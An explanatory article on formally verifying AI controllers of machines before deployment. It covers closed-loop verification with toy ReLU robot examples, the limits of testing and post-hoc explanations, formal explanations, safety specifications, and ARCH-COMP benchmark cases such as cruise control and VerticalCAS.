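# Verifying AI decision-making models before deployment: how to establish safe operation ahead of time

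## What is verified, and why before the machine runs

Verifying an AI decision-making model means establishing, before the trained model controls a machine, that its decisions will keep the machine within stated safety limits. These models issue commands that a machine carries out at once, such as a walking robot's next joint movement, a car's braking, or the signal that drops a saw blade. The field draws on control engineering, the study of machines that act on feedback, and on formal verification, the part of computer science that uses mathematical proof to show that hardware or software does what its designers specified.

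A decision model is a trained model whose outputs a machine executes directly. People review most AI output before acting on it. A radiologist can reject a suggested diagnosis, for example, and a programmer can decline a suggested line of code. No one reviews a decision model's outputs before the machine executes them, and often there would be no time to.

### Decisions that nobody checks

Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, a robot maker's account of its own product, describes a neural network that controls a humanoid robot and has 10 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The network reads the state of the joints and the motion of the body, and sends commands to the joint motors 1,000 times a second. A person takes about a fifth of a second to react, and in that time the motors receive another 200 commands. The network replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++, which engineers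 could check by reading line by line. Nobody can check 10 million parameters that way. In *Reluplex*, a paper on proving properties of neural networks, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) call manual reasoning about large networks impossible.

A sliding table saw from the German firm Altendorf has two cameras and software trained to find hands in their images. When a hand comes too close, the blade stops and drops, within a quarter of a second according to Altendorf's *World First*. The dangerous mistake is a missed hand, and only the operator whose hand it is is in a position to notice. The German accident insurers' institute for occupational safety, IFA (2024), tested the system with different skin colours, tattoos, dirt, lighting and hand positions, and it passed. IFA still classed it as an assistance system, not a protective device, so the saw must keep its ordinary blade guard. A protective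 device would have to be shown to recognise all hands in every work situation, and IFA holds that nobody can prove this where machine learning is involved. That is fair for the saw, because nobody can write a formula for what every possible image of a hand looks like. Researchers have, however, proved properties of trained networks over every permitted input where the input is a handful of numbers, such as distances and speeds, so the claim is too broad for machine learning in general.

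On 23 January 2026, an empty driverless Waymo taxi was travelling at 17 mph near a school in Santa Monica when a nine-year-old ran into the road between two stopped cars. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), records that the car braked but hit the child, who reported minor injuries. Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) quotes Waymo's statement that the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Slowing that much takes about 0.6 seconds at 8 metres per second squared, a hard stop on a dry road. A Waymo remote assistant in Michigan contacted the emergency services afterwards.

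Waymo estimates from its own modelling that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph, so the car may well have done better than a person would. Either way, nobody could have overruled it. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has since opened an investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), into whether the car was cautious enough so close to a school at drop-off time, which depends largely on how it was driving before the child appeared. Even a passenger may have little to intervene with. Tesla put its Cybercab into commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026, and NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) notes that the cars lack a permanently attached brake pedal or steering wheel.

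For machines like these, the last point at which a person can reject a bad decision lies before the machine starts.

### A neural network in a loop

A decision model that steers a physical process is a controller, and many controllers are now neural networks. A neural network takes in numbers, such as sensor readings, and passes them through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the sum. A very common activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each layer's results become the next layer's inputs, and the last layer produces the output, such as a speed or a steering angle.

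Training sets the network's weights and biases. If they stay fixed afterward, the network is an ordinary, though very long, mathematical function that always gives the same output for the same input, which makes proof possible.

One neuron is enough for a working example. A robot rolls towards a wall, and d is the gap between them in metres. The network takes d as its only input, with weight 1 and bias −0.5, and commands a speed, in metres per second, of

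ReLU(d − 0.5).

At 2 metres the robot moves at 1.5 m/s, at 1 metre it creeps along at 0.5 m/s, and at half a metre or less it stands still. The network renews its decision every 0.5 seconds and the robot holds its speed in between, so the next gap is

d − 0.5 · ReLU(d − 0.5).

The half outside the brackets is the half-second between decisions, and the half inside is the half-metre that the robot should keep from the wall. The robot starts with d anywhere between 1 and 2, and d must never fall below 0.5.

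Engineers call the physical system under control the plant, and describe it by equations of motion. The robot's equation is very simple because it lets the robot reach any speed instantly, which no real robot does. The controller and plant together form the closed loop, in which each decision changes the state used for the next one. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, write the loop as x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t))), where x(t) is the state at step t, π is the controller and f is the plant. For the robot, x is the gap, π is the single neuron, and f subtracts half the commanded speed from the gap. Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, also include noise in the sensor reading before it reaches the network and disturbances in the plant, both of which every real machine has.

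Verification has to include the plant because the same network can be safe with one plant and dangerous with another. For gaps between 1 and 2 metres, the neuron's output lies between 0.5 and 1.5 m/s. This result comes from an open-loop check, which examines the network's outputs for a range of inputs with no plant attached, so it holds for any robot. But suppose the network stays the same and the robot renews its decision every 1.5 seconds instead of every half-second. From 2 metres it sets off at 1.5 m/s, would cover 2.25 metres before the next decision, and hits the wall. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of an automated drug-delivery system, makes the general point that tools that verify a network in isolation cannot establish that the closed loop stays safe over time.

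### What test runs leave out

One way to check the robot is to try it. If it again decides every half second and starts 2 metres from the wall, its first command is 1.5 m/s, which shrinks the gap to 1.25 metres. Its second command is 0.75 m/s, which shrinks the gap to 0.875 metres. The robot slows down as it nears the wall, so this run looks safe.

That is one run from one start. Infinitely many other starts lie between 1 and 2 metres, and a million runs would still try only finitely many of them. With a single neuron this objection sounds pedantic, since two neighbouring starts can hardly lead to very different results. Three more neurons are enough to change that. Let the network command

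ReLU(d − 0.5) + 10,000 · ReLU(d − 1.5002) − 20,000 · ReLU(d − 1.5005) + 10,000 · ReLU(d − 1.5008).

The new terms cancel everywhere except between 1.5002 and 1.5008 metres, where they add a spike that peaks at 3 m/s. Suppose a tester tries every start from 1 to 2 metres in steps of one millimetre, for 1,001 runs. Each run comes out exactly as it did with the single neuron, because 1.500 and 1.501 lie on either side of the spike and the first step takes the robot well clear of it. But a robot that starts at 1.5005 metres sets off at about 4 m/s and reaches the wall in under half a second.

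Nobody would design such a network, but training could produce one because nobody chooses the weights by hand. In their survey *Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues (2018) attribute much of the recent interest in proof to the discovery of adversarial perturbations, which are minimal changes to a correctly classified input that make the network misclassify it.

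### Testing, proof, monitoring and explanation

A failed test shows that the machine is unsafe. Passing tests show only what happened in those runs, and at best support a claim about how probable failure is. A proof is also done before deployment, but it works on a mathematical description of the network and plant, and it covers all starts at once. *DeepSafe* (2017), an early paper on robustness, draws this contrast between finite sets of inputs and any possible input. For the robot, a proof would assume only that d begins between 1 and 2 and derive that d never falls below 0.5, so it would cover a start at 1.5005 that tests might miss. But the proof depends on an accurate description. If the real wheels slip and the equation doesn't include slipping, the proof does not apply to the real robot.

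A runtime monitor is a separate check that can override or stop the decision model while the machine runs. For instance, a second distance sensor can cut the motor at 0.6 metres. This helps only if the robot can still stop in the remaining space, and at 4 m/s it goes from 0.6 to 0.5 metres in 25 milliseconds.

A post-hoc explanation is an account, produced after a decision, of which inputs or features led to it. For the robot with the spike, it might correctly trace the high speed to the distance reading. That would help an investigator, but it comes after the robot has hit the wall and covers only one of the possible starts. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (2026) rates LIME and SHAP, two widely used explanation methods, as unable to work in real time. It also notes that monitors detect violations without explaining how the decisions were made.

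*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of software agents built on language models, also sorts checks by their timing, and concludes that after-the-fact analysis helps with auditing but cannot prevent harm during execution. The pre-execution checks it describes require the agent's complete plan. A controller has no such plan, since each command depends on sensor readings from a moment earlier. A proof about a controller must therefore cover every path the closed loop could take.

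### Verified, falsified, unknown

A proof requires an exact claim. The specification states precisely what must always, never or only rarely happen; for the robot, d must never fall below 0.5. The claim covers an operating domain, the range of conditions in which the machine is supposed to run. For the robot, this is starts between 1 and 2 metres. The claim also depends on an environment model, the assumptions about everything outside the controller. Here, the assumptions are that the wall stays put, the sensor is accurate, and the robot reaches its commanded speed at once.

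A verification tool then returns one of three verdicts. α,β-CROWN, the program that Li and colleagues describe, prints them as "verified", "falsified" and "unknown". "Verified" means that the tool has proved that the specification holds. "Falsified" means that it has found a counterexample, a specific starting state or input from which the machine violates the specification, such as 1.5005 metres for the network with the spike. "Unknown" means that it has done neither.

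That last verdict is common because exact answers take a lot of computation. Tools usually compute an over-approximation, a set certain to contain every possible behaviour and usually some impossible ones too. If this larger set stays clear of the forbidden states, so does the real closed loop, as Everett and colleagues point out. If it overlaps with them, the check is inconclusive. For example, if a rough calculation shows only that the robot's next gap is at least 0.25 metres, the robot may still keep its half-metre, and someone has to do a finer calculation to find out.

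A method is sound if it never reports "safe" when its model contains a violation. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always printed "unknown" would be sound. A method is complete if, given enough time, it always answers "verified" or "falsified". According to *DeepSafe*, Reluplex, the method of Katz and colleagues, is both sound and complete. But Katz and colleagues show that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case, and a complete tool can still hit its time limit and return "unknown". Testing can falsify a property but can never verify one over an infinite range of starts.

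### Origins

Researchers first developed formal verification for computer chips and programs. In the early 1980s Edmund Clarke, Allen Emerson and Joseph Sifakis developed model checking, which explores every state that a finite design can reach. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely discovered that Intel's Pentium processor gave wrong results for certain divisions. The error affected only about one random division in nine billion, which ordinary testing can easily miss, and led to an expensive recall. Most or all leading hardware companies now use formal verification, and researchers have applied it to whole pieces of software, including the seL4 operating-system kernel and the CompCert compiler.

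Verification of neural networks came later. A 2001 paper by Zakrzewski analysed a network's accuracy mathematically, but Leofante and colleagues date the first automated verification to Pulina and Tacchella in 2010, whose networks had tens of neurons. In 2017 Katz and colleagues applied Reluplex to a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, made up of 45 networks of 300 ReLUs each. They proved, for example, that the networks always report "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. These checks were open-loop, but closed-loop verification has since become a specialism of its own. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists the VNN-COMP competition for tools that verify trained networks, and a separate category in the ARCH-COMP competition for networks that control a plant. Tools can also run on graphics processors now, where α,β-CROWN can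 process tens of thousands of regions of the input space at once.

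## Why explaining a decision does not show that the model is safe

Explainable AI, or XAI, is the best-known response to networks that nobody can read. Its methods give people an account of how a model reached its output. Most of these accounts are post-hoc explanations, which concern a decision the model has already made. Even a perfectly accurate explanation of one decision does not show what the model will do in other situations, which a machine that acts alone will also meet. In *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024) count the lack of explanations among the safety problems of machine learning in cars, and argue that explanations can make self-driving safer. This is probably true, and there is some evidence for it from a test track.

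### What the main methods compute

A common way to explain an image model's decision is a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the image that most influenced the output. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways to make one. One is to compute the gradient, which is how steeply the output rises or falls as each pixel changes. The other is to alter parts of the image and record how much the output changes.

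LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) works for any kind of model. It makes many slightly altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple formula, such as a weighted sum of the inputs, to the results. The formula is meant to approximate the model's outputs for inputs close to the original. Jia and colleagues note that LIME assumes such a formula exists.

SHAP measures how much each input contributed to an output. It divides the difference between that output and the model's average output among the inputs, using a method from game theory for splitting a payoff among players. If the inputs' values are revealed one at a time, each new value shifts the expected output. An input's share is its shift, averaged over every possible order of revealing the values.

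A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the model to reach another decision. *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who did not get a loan and learns which change in their details would have led to another outcome.

All four methods start from an input that somebody has picked, such as the robot's reading of 2 metres, and account for the output there. The robot's specification has a different logical form:

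for every starting gap d(0) from 1 to 2 metres, and for every step t, d(t) ≥ 0.5.

No list of explained decisions can establish this, just as no number of test runs can.

### Two robots with the same explanation

Take the one-neuron robot and add a second neuron, so that it commands a speed of

ReLU(d − 0.5) + 10 · ReLU(0.7 − d).

The new term is zero whenever the gap is 0.7 metres or more. Below that, it makes the robot speed up as it nears the wall. The table compares the original robot with the altered one. The first four rows give explanations of the decision at 2 metres. For these, LIME uses readings between 1.5 and 2.5 metres, and SHAP takes its average over the permitted starts.

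| Method | Question | Original robot | Altered robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How does the speed respond to a tiny change in the gap? | 1 m/s per metre | 1 m/s per metre |
| LIME | Which simple formula fits the speeds near 2 metres? | d − 0.5 | d − 0.5 |
| SHAP | How far does this gap move the speed from its average? | +0.5 m/s | +0.5 m/s |
| Counterfactual | What is the closest gap at which the speed would be 1 m/s or less? | 1.5 metres | 1.5 metres |
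| Verification | Does the gap stay at 0.5 metres or more from every permitted start? | Yes | No |

The original robot halves its distance from the half-metre line at every step, so it never crosses the line. The altered robot, starting 1 metre from the wall, moves to 0.75 and then 0.625 metres. It then commands a speed of 0.875 m/s, which takes it to 0.19 metres from the wall. When it starts from 2 metres, where the explanation looks sensible, it hits the wall on its fifth command.

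None of the explanations is wrong. The two robots behave identically around 2 metres, so correct explanations of that behaviour must be identical too. Other settings would help a little. If SHAP averages over all gaps from 0.5 to 2 metres, the share at 2 metres is 0.75 m/s for the original robot and about 0.62 m/s for the altered one, but 0.62 does not suggest a collision. An explanation of the decision at 0.65 metres would expose the fault at once, because the speed there rises by 9 m/s for every metre the gap shrinks. But someone would have to think to ask about 0.65 metres, which lies outside the range of permitted starts.

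Explanations of the network also leave out the plant. The original robot crashes if it updates its decision only every 1.5 seconds, but all four of its explanations stay the same.

### What a local explanation can rule out

The problem extends beyond contrived cases like the altered robot. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proves that, without some limit on the model's complexity, common explanations give no information about its outputs on other inputs.

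Their setup begins with a person who knows only that the decision function belongs to some class F, such as all differentiable functions, and who sees its output for one input x₀. Let F_predict be the functions in F that give this output at x₀, and let F_explain be those that also have the same explanation there. Now draw a random sample S of n inputs. The explanation is informative if there is some chance that the functions in F_explain can produce fewer patterns of outputs on the sample than the functions in F_predict. In symbols,

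Pr(F_explain|S ⊊ F_predict|S) > 0,

where |S means that only the outputs on the sample count. This is a low bar, and an explanation clears it by restricting the function in even a tiny region around x₀.

For differentiable functions, knowing the gradient at an input x₀ as well as the output there does not further narrow down the function's possible outputs on a sample of inputs. This theorem assumes that the inputs come from a closed and bounded region, every part of which has some chance of turning up in the sample. Any function with the right output at x₀ can be bent to have the required slope there, within a neighbourhood so small that it contains none of the sampled inputs, which leaves the outputs on the sample unchanged. Limiting the slope's size makes no difference, because the slope can still change arbitrarily fast. Similar arguments apply to SHAP for decision trees of unlimited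 depth, and to counterfactuals that are not guaranteed to be the closest. Explaining more decisions does not help either, since these results hold for any finite number of explanations.

Extra information about the function helps. Suppose we know that the robot's network is a single neuron, ReLU(w·d + b). The speed of 1.5 m/s and the slope of 1 at 2 metres then imply that w = 1 and b = −0.5, so the explanation reveals the entire function. If the network could have a second neuron, the altered robot would fit the same facts. Günther and colleagues similarly show that gradients become informative when there is a known limit on how fast the slope can change, and that SHAP becomes informative when there is a known limit on the tree's depth.

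They stress that an informative explanation may still be too weak to be useful. Suppose an engineer guarantees that the robot's speed never changes by more than 1 m/s per metre of gap. If the robot moves at 1.5 m/s when the gap is 2 metres, it moves at no more than 2.5 m/s when the gap is 1 metre. This guarantee rules out many networks but not a crash, because in half a second at 2.5 m/s the robot travels 1.25 metres, which is more than the remaining gap.

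The theorems cover only tables of numbers, with images and text left to future work. They also concern what a person can rule out with certainty, so many explanations together might still show that bad behaviour is improbable. Every real network has a fixed number of neurons and so belongs to a limited class, but this may not help much. For trees of depth K, the proof that SHAP is informative relies on samples of about 2^K inputs, which is over a billion for a depth of 30. Three extra neurons were also enough to give the robot a spike that 1,001 test runs missed.

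A verification tool takes all of the model's weights as input, so the function it checks is fully specified. Verification is hard because it requires a lot of computation.

### Unfaithful explanations

The robots' explanations were exact, but many explanation methods only approximate the model. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers and comparing the maps before and after. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change completely, but some methods produced much the same map. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) recount in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* that critics of post-hoc explanation cite this result because it means an untrained model can come with a reassuring explanation.

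In 2022, Adebayo and others found that explanations may fail to reveal a model's reliance on spurious correlations. Different methods also often explain the same decision differently, with no way to tell which explanation is right. A dishonest developer can also build a model whose explanations look harmless.

More encouragingly, networks trained to withstand small changes in the input tend to have gradients that people can make sense of. Günther and colleagues connect this with their theorem that gradients carry information only if they cannot change too fast.

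### The case for explanations

Hatherley and colleagues defend post-hoc explanations while accepting that they are approximations. They argue that people rely on human experts' explanations of their own judgements, even though these often fail to match how the experts reached them. They cite an experiment in which radiologists used an AI system to help look for lung lesions in chest X-rays. The radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when they also saw saliency maps, because they more often followed the system when it was right and overruled it when it was wrong. Other experiments found that explanations made people trust a system too much. Hatherley and colleagues reply that systems can be designed to reduce this, for example by making doctors give their own judgement before they see the system's.

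This defence of explanations is reasonable in medicine because a doctor can reject the output, but a decision model has no such reviewer.

Jia and colleagues give a reason to use explanations before deployment. Medicine often has no complete specification to verify a model against, since doctors may disagree about the best treatment and patients differ. If explanations show that a model bases its predictions on valid clinical factors, experts have some evidence that it has learned the right task. Jia and colleagues include such evidence in a safety case (a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use) for a model that advises on when to take patients off a ventilator. They conclude that explanations are valuable in such an argument but not enough on their own. A proof is not enough on its own either, because it shows only that a model meets its specification, which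 may be the wrong one.

Certification experts also see a limited role for explanations. Fresz and colleagues interviewed 15 people in early 2024, all from or living in Germany, Austria or Switzerland, who knew both explanation methods and certification. Several had successfully used explanations to find errors in models and to check whether a model's behaviour was plausible. Some expected explanations to matter little for certification, and others wanted them as one small piece of evidence alongside testing and formal verification. Two interviewees were concerned that certifiers check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the standard but assume the evidence itself is correct, when an explanation can be wrong even if nobody has cheated.

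Self-driving cars provide the most striking case for explanations. Researchers at MIT and the robotaxi company Motional developed CW-Net, a module that engineers insert into the middle of a car's path-planning network. The module translates the network's internal signals into concepts such as "close to cyclist", and the last part of the network has to plan from those concepts. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026), Motional's own account, stresses that the concepts on the display determine the driving, so the explanations are not post-hoc.

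In one test, a car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the safety driver blamed the cone. The car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone. The display accurately showed that the planner was reacting to a stopped vehicle, but no such vehicle existed.

In another test, the car repeatedly stopped for a cyclist, and the driver wrongly assumed that the planner had accounted for the cyclist. According to MIT AeroAstro's *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the planner had chosen a path that would have caused a collision, and the emergency braking stopped the car. After learning this, the driver took more care around the cyclist. A larger online study with non-experts also found that the explanations helped people predict what a car would do.

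The cyclist test exposed a fault that ordinary test runs can miss. Every run ended with the car safely stopped, so a tester who looked only at the outcome would have passed a dangerous planner. But if the display had read "close to cyclist", it would have shown only that the planner took account of this cyclist on this approach, not that it would do so for any other cyclist. A faithful explanation can reveal that a model is unsafe, much as a failed test can, but a reassuring one does not show that the model is safe.

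### Explanations that are themselves proved

Some explanations cover a whole region, and those that come with a proof are called formal explanations. Anchors, another post-hoc method, show the difference a proof makes. An anchor is a rule that defines a region around the input, given together with its precision, the share of that region where the model gives the same answer as for the input.

When the altered robot's gap is 2 metres, its next gap will respect the half-metre limit. The anchor "because the gap is between 0.6 and 2 metres" explains this with a precision of about 94% if all those gaps are equally likely. The robot breaks the limit in the other 6%, and the anchor doesn't show where those gaps are. The rule "because the gap is between 0.7 and 2 metres" has a precision of exactly 100%, so it is a guarantee. Günther and colleagues prove that, for decision trees of unlimited depth,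 anchors are informative at 100% precision and uninformative at any precision between 0 and 100%.

Similarly, only some counterfactuals come with a safety guarantee. For a gap of 2 metres, the closest counterfactual is a gap just below 0.682 metres, from which the altered robot would break the limit in one step. A tool that proves no closer counterfactual exists also proves that every gap between these two is safe for one step. Practical counterfactual programs search for a nearby change without proving that nothing closer exists, so their answers don't guarantee that the gaps in between are safe.

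Another kind of formal explanation is a set of inputs that fixes the output whatever values the other inputs take. Katz and colleagues' result that a distant enough aircraft always leads to "clear of conflict" has much the same form. Finding any of these explanations is a verification problem, because a tool has to show that no input in a region changes the answer. The tool can use bound propagation, which computes guaranteed limits on a network's output over a whole region, but like other verification tools it needs a great deal of computation.

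Even a proved explanation may cover too little of the model's behaviour. The altered robot is guaranteed to be safe for one step from any gap between 0.7 and 2 metres, but if it starts at 2 metres, the gap shrinks to 0.53 metres in four steps, and by then the guarantee no longer applies.

Other researchers verify first and explain afterwards. In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) work with models that learn by trial and error. They describe the environment as a finite set of states with known probabilities of moving between them, and compute the risk of every action in every state. They use these risks to build a shield, a runtime monitor that blocks actions that are too risky. For a simulated car on a three-lane highway, the shield is a table with 232,216 entries, too many for a person to take in. A decision tree with 57 nodes sorts the same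 states into safe, critical, dangerous and unsafe, and smaller trees show which actions the shield allows and why.

These trees match the shield exactly, so they do not mislead the way an approximation can. But they describe the shield, not the network behind it. The car's safety comes from the risk calculation and the shield's intervention while the car drives, and it also depends on an accurate description of the environment. Rieder and colleagues measured only the trees' size, so whether people find them helpful is still unknown.

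Gross and Spieker (2025), in *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, trained a neural network to drive a simulated taxi that must not run out of fuel, and used a model checker to prove that it completes two jobs with probability 1. They then measured which neurons tend to be active together in the 206 states that the proof covers, and used this to rank the inputs. The passenger's destination and the number of completed jobs ranked highest. When Gross and Spieker cut the connections from these inputs, the probability of completing two jobs fell from 1 to 0.25, so the network does need them. The ranking would be more convincing if cutting low-ranked inputs had made no difference, but they do not report that test. The proof came from the model checker and does not depend on the ranking.

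### Which tool for which job

When a model advises a person who makes the decision, an explanation is a sensible aid, provided that trials with real users show it improves their decisions and the person has time to use it. Atakishiyev and colleagues estimate that the handover from a self-driving system to a human driver takes a few seconds in most cases, which leaves little time to read a display. A safety driver benefits mainly from learning in advance where the car is likely to fail, as with the cyclist.

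Explanations are most useful for investigating incidents, because an investigation concerns one decision or a short series of them. After the collision in Santa Monica, for example, investigators could ask which sensor readings led the car to brake when it did. They need an explanation that is faithful to the model, so a built-in one like CW-Net's is better than a saliency map that might look the same for an untrained network.

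Debugging requires both verification and explanation. A verifier can find a counterexample, such as the altered robot starting at 1 metre, and an explanation of the command at 0.625 metres then leads the engineer to the faulty neuron. Explanations can also reveal that a model works for the wrong reasons, even if it has met its specification so far.

An explanation can be a reason not to release a machine that acts alone. The planner that ignored the cyclist, for example, should not have gone into service. Approving such a machine requires evidence about all the states it may encounter, either a proof that it stays within its limits or a statistical bound on how often it fails.

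## Stating the claim: operating conditions, environment and safety limits

Before anyone can prove that a machine stays within its limits, or estimate how often it fails, somebody has to write the limits down. Engineers start from hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, define a hazard as a circumstance with an unacceptably high risk of leading to harm. For the robot that rolls towards a wall, the hazard is a collision with the wall. Engineers turn this into a requirement about the world, that the robot stops short of the wall, and then into a specification that a program can check. The robot's specification has four parts:

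- **Permitted starting states:** the gap d is between 1 and 2 metres.
- **Environment model:** the wall stays put, the sensor is exact, and the robot reaches its commanded speed at once and holds it for half a second.
- **Property:** d is at least 0.5 metres.
- **Time horizon:** the property holds at every step, for ever.

Changing any of the four results in a different claim. For example, if the robot updates its decision only every 1.5 seconds, the environment model changes and the claim becomes false.

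Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish verification, which can in principle be perfectly accurate, from validation, the judgment of whether the requirements make the system safe. No tool can do validation, because it depends on what people know about the world. They add that assumptions about the environment are often the most difficult and fault-prone part of the engineering effort.

### Writing properties down

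Temporal logic is ordinary logic with added symbols for time. G ("globally") means "at every moment" and F ("future") means "at some moment", and a subscript gives the period in seconds. The ordinary symbols ¬ and ∧ mean "not" and "and". The robot's property is G(d ≥ 0.5), which means that d is at least 0.5 at every moment. Most of the examples below come from the *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), which describes this year's competition for tools that verify neural networks in a closed loop.

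| Form | Notation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Never enter a region | G[0,3] ¬unsafe | A rotating body avoids certain combinations of spin and orientation for 3 seconds |
| Reach a goal | F[0,10] goal | A simple car model reaches a small target area within 10 seconds |
| Stay within bounds | G[0,20] inside | A cart on a spring keeps all four of its state variables between −2 and 2 for 20 seconds |
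| Reach a goal and avoid a region | G[0,6] ¬obstacle ∧ F[6,6] goal | A robot avoids an obstacle and is in the goal area at 6 seconds |
| Fail with at most a given probability | P(F[0,T] failure) ≤ p | An airliner has a catastrophic failure at most about once in a billion flight hours |

The period a claim covers need not start at time zero. In one benchmark, a cart balancing a pole must keep it almost perfectly still and upright between 8 and 10 seconds, with no condition on how the pole moves before then.

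### Cruise control, worked through

A benchmark in the same competition tests adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the car ahead. The controller is a neural network with five layers of 20 neurons each, and it updates its command every tenth of a second.

At the start, the controlled car travels at 30 to 30.2 m/s (about 108 km/h) and the lead car at 32 to 32.2 m/s. The ranges for their positions put the gap between 79 and 100 metres. In the environment model, the lead car suddenly brakes, with a commanded acceleration of −2 m/s², and both cars respond to commands with a slight lag. For the next 5 seconds, the gap D must stay above 10 metres plus 1.4 seconds' worth of the controlled car's own speed v:

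G[0,5] (D ≥ 10 + 1.4 · v).

At 30 m/s the car needs a gap of 52 metres, and at 20 m/s it needs 38. All four tools in the competition verified the property, each in at most about 3 seconds. One of them, immrax, models the network as responding continuously instead of ten times a second, so it verified a slightly different property.

The verdict "verified" does not show that this network brakes at all, because a car that never brakes also meets the specification. If a car starts at the smallest permitted gap and holds 30.2 m/s regardless of the lead car, the benchmark's equations give a gap of about 67 metres after 5 seconds, when the lead car is travelling at about 23 m/s. The property requires only 52.3 metres. The car would break the distance limit less than two seconds after the horizon ends, and would hit the lead car a little over ten seconds from the start.

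The specification also omits most of what makes following another car dangerous. The lead car brakes at a quarter of the rate of a hard stop on a dry road, no third car cuts in, and the sensors make no errors. The permitted speeds span only 0.2 m/s, so covering a motorway operating domain would take many such claims. These limits matter little for a benchmark meant to compare tools, but they mean the result is not evidence that a car is safe.

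### An assumption that decides the verdict

VerticalCAS is a set of neural networks that advise a pilot to climb, descend or carry on when another aircraft approaches. Because the pilot carries out the advice, VerticalCAS is not strictly a decision model, so the benchmark includes the pilot in the environment model. After an advisory such as "do not descend", the pilot may accelerate upward at g/4, 7g/24 or g/3, where g is gravitational acceleration, 32.2 ft/s².

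The pilot's aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above the other one and is descending towards it. The two must be more than 100 feet apart vertically at each one-second check over the next ten seconds. For an initial descent rate of 22.5 ft/s, the tools CORA and CROWN-Reach both showed that this requirement holds if the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, but fails if the pilot always picks the one that brings the aircraft closest together.

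The benchmark's equations show how close the two cases are. Suppose the aircraft start 129 feet apart and the system advises "do not descend" for the first three seconds.

| Time | Separation with the middle choice (9.4 ft/s²) | Separation with the worst choice (8.05 ft/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 129 ft | 129 ft |
| 1 s | 111.2 ft | 110.5 ft |
| 2 s | 102.8 ft | 100.1 ft |
| 3 s | 103.8 ft | 97.7 ft |

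A difference of about 4% of gravitational acceleration in the pilot's pull-up changes the result from "verified" to "falsified", even though the networks are the same.

The written specification requires safety for every choice the pilot could make, so it is false at −22.5. The organisers allowed the middle-choice version because some tools cannot keep track of every choice. Even the worst-choice version follows only one sequence of accelerations, out of up to 59,049 possible with three options a second for ten seconds. Each choice also affects the next advisory, so the choice that looks worst now may not lead to the worst outcome.

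The time horizon is also odd, because the aircraft start 25 seconds away from passing each other and the specification covers only the first ten. A violation therefore means that they are at similar heights at least 15 seconds before they would pass, and a verified result does not cover the moment when they could collide.

### One policy against a whole family of environments

The cruise-control benchmark has one lead car that brakes in one way. In *Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, Ul Ain, Kole and colleagues (2026) make the environment one of the unknowns. They ask whether a drone with a fixed mission policy meets its mission requirements for every permitted arrangement of obstacles, no-fly zones and altitude limits.

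They put the question to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a list of logical and arithmetic conditions. The conditions describe how the drone moves from step to step, how its battery drains, which environments are allowed, and what counts as a failed mission. If the solver finds values that fit, they form a counterexample, which consists of a particular environment and a flight that fails in it. If the solver shows that no values fit, the policy meets its requirements in every environment within the bounds, whereas simulation could test only a sample of them.

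The guarantee applies only within the model's bounds, so if the model allows at most three obstacles, the result does not cover four. The model is also abstract. It represents movement in discrete steps, and its listed components do not include wind.

*Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) gives a drone example in which wind is the main concern. It takes the probabilities of different wind conditions from historical weather data for a valley, then computes the probability that, in weather drawn from those data, at least one policy meets the specification. This claim is weaker because it tolerates failure in some weather and allows a different policy for each kind of weather, whereas Ul Ain and colleagues hold one policy fixed. But it doesn't need a hard limit on how bad the weather can get, which may make it the more honest choice for wind.

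### How specifications go wrong

The most serious mistake in a specification is to leave out a hazard. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a 2023 accident in San Francisco in which a human driver struck a pedestrian, who ended up under a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car then dragged the pedestrian several yards. A specification about avoiding collisions would not have covered the dragging, which happened after the impact. Cruise lost its licence to operate in the city, though Bloomfield and Rushby think its poor initial response to the incident probably contributed.

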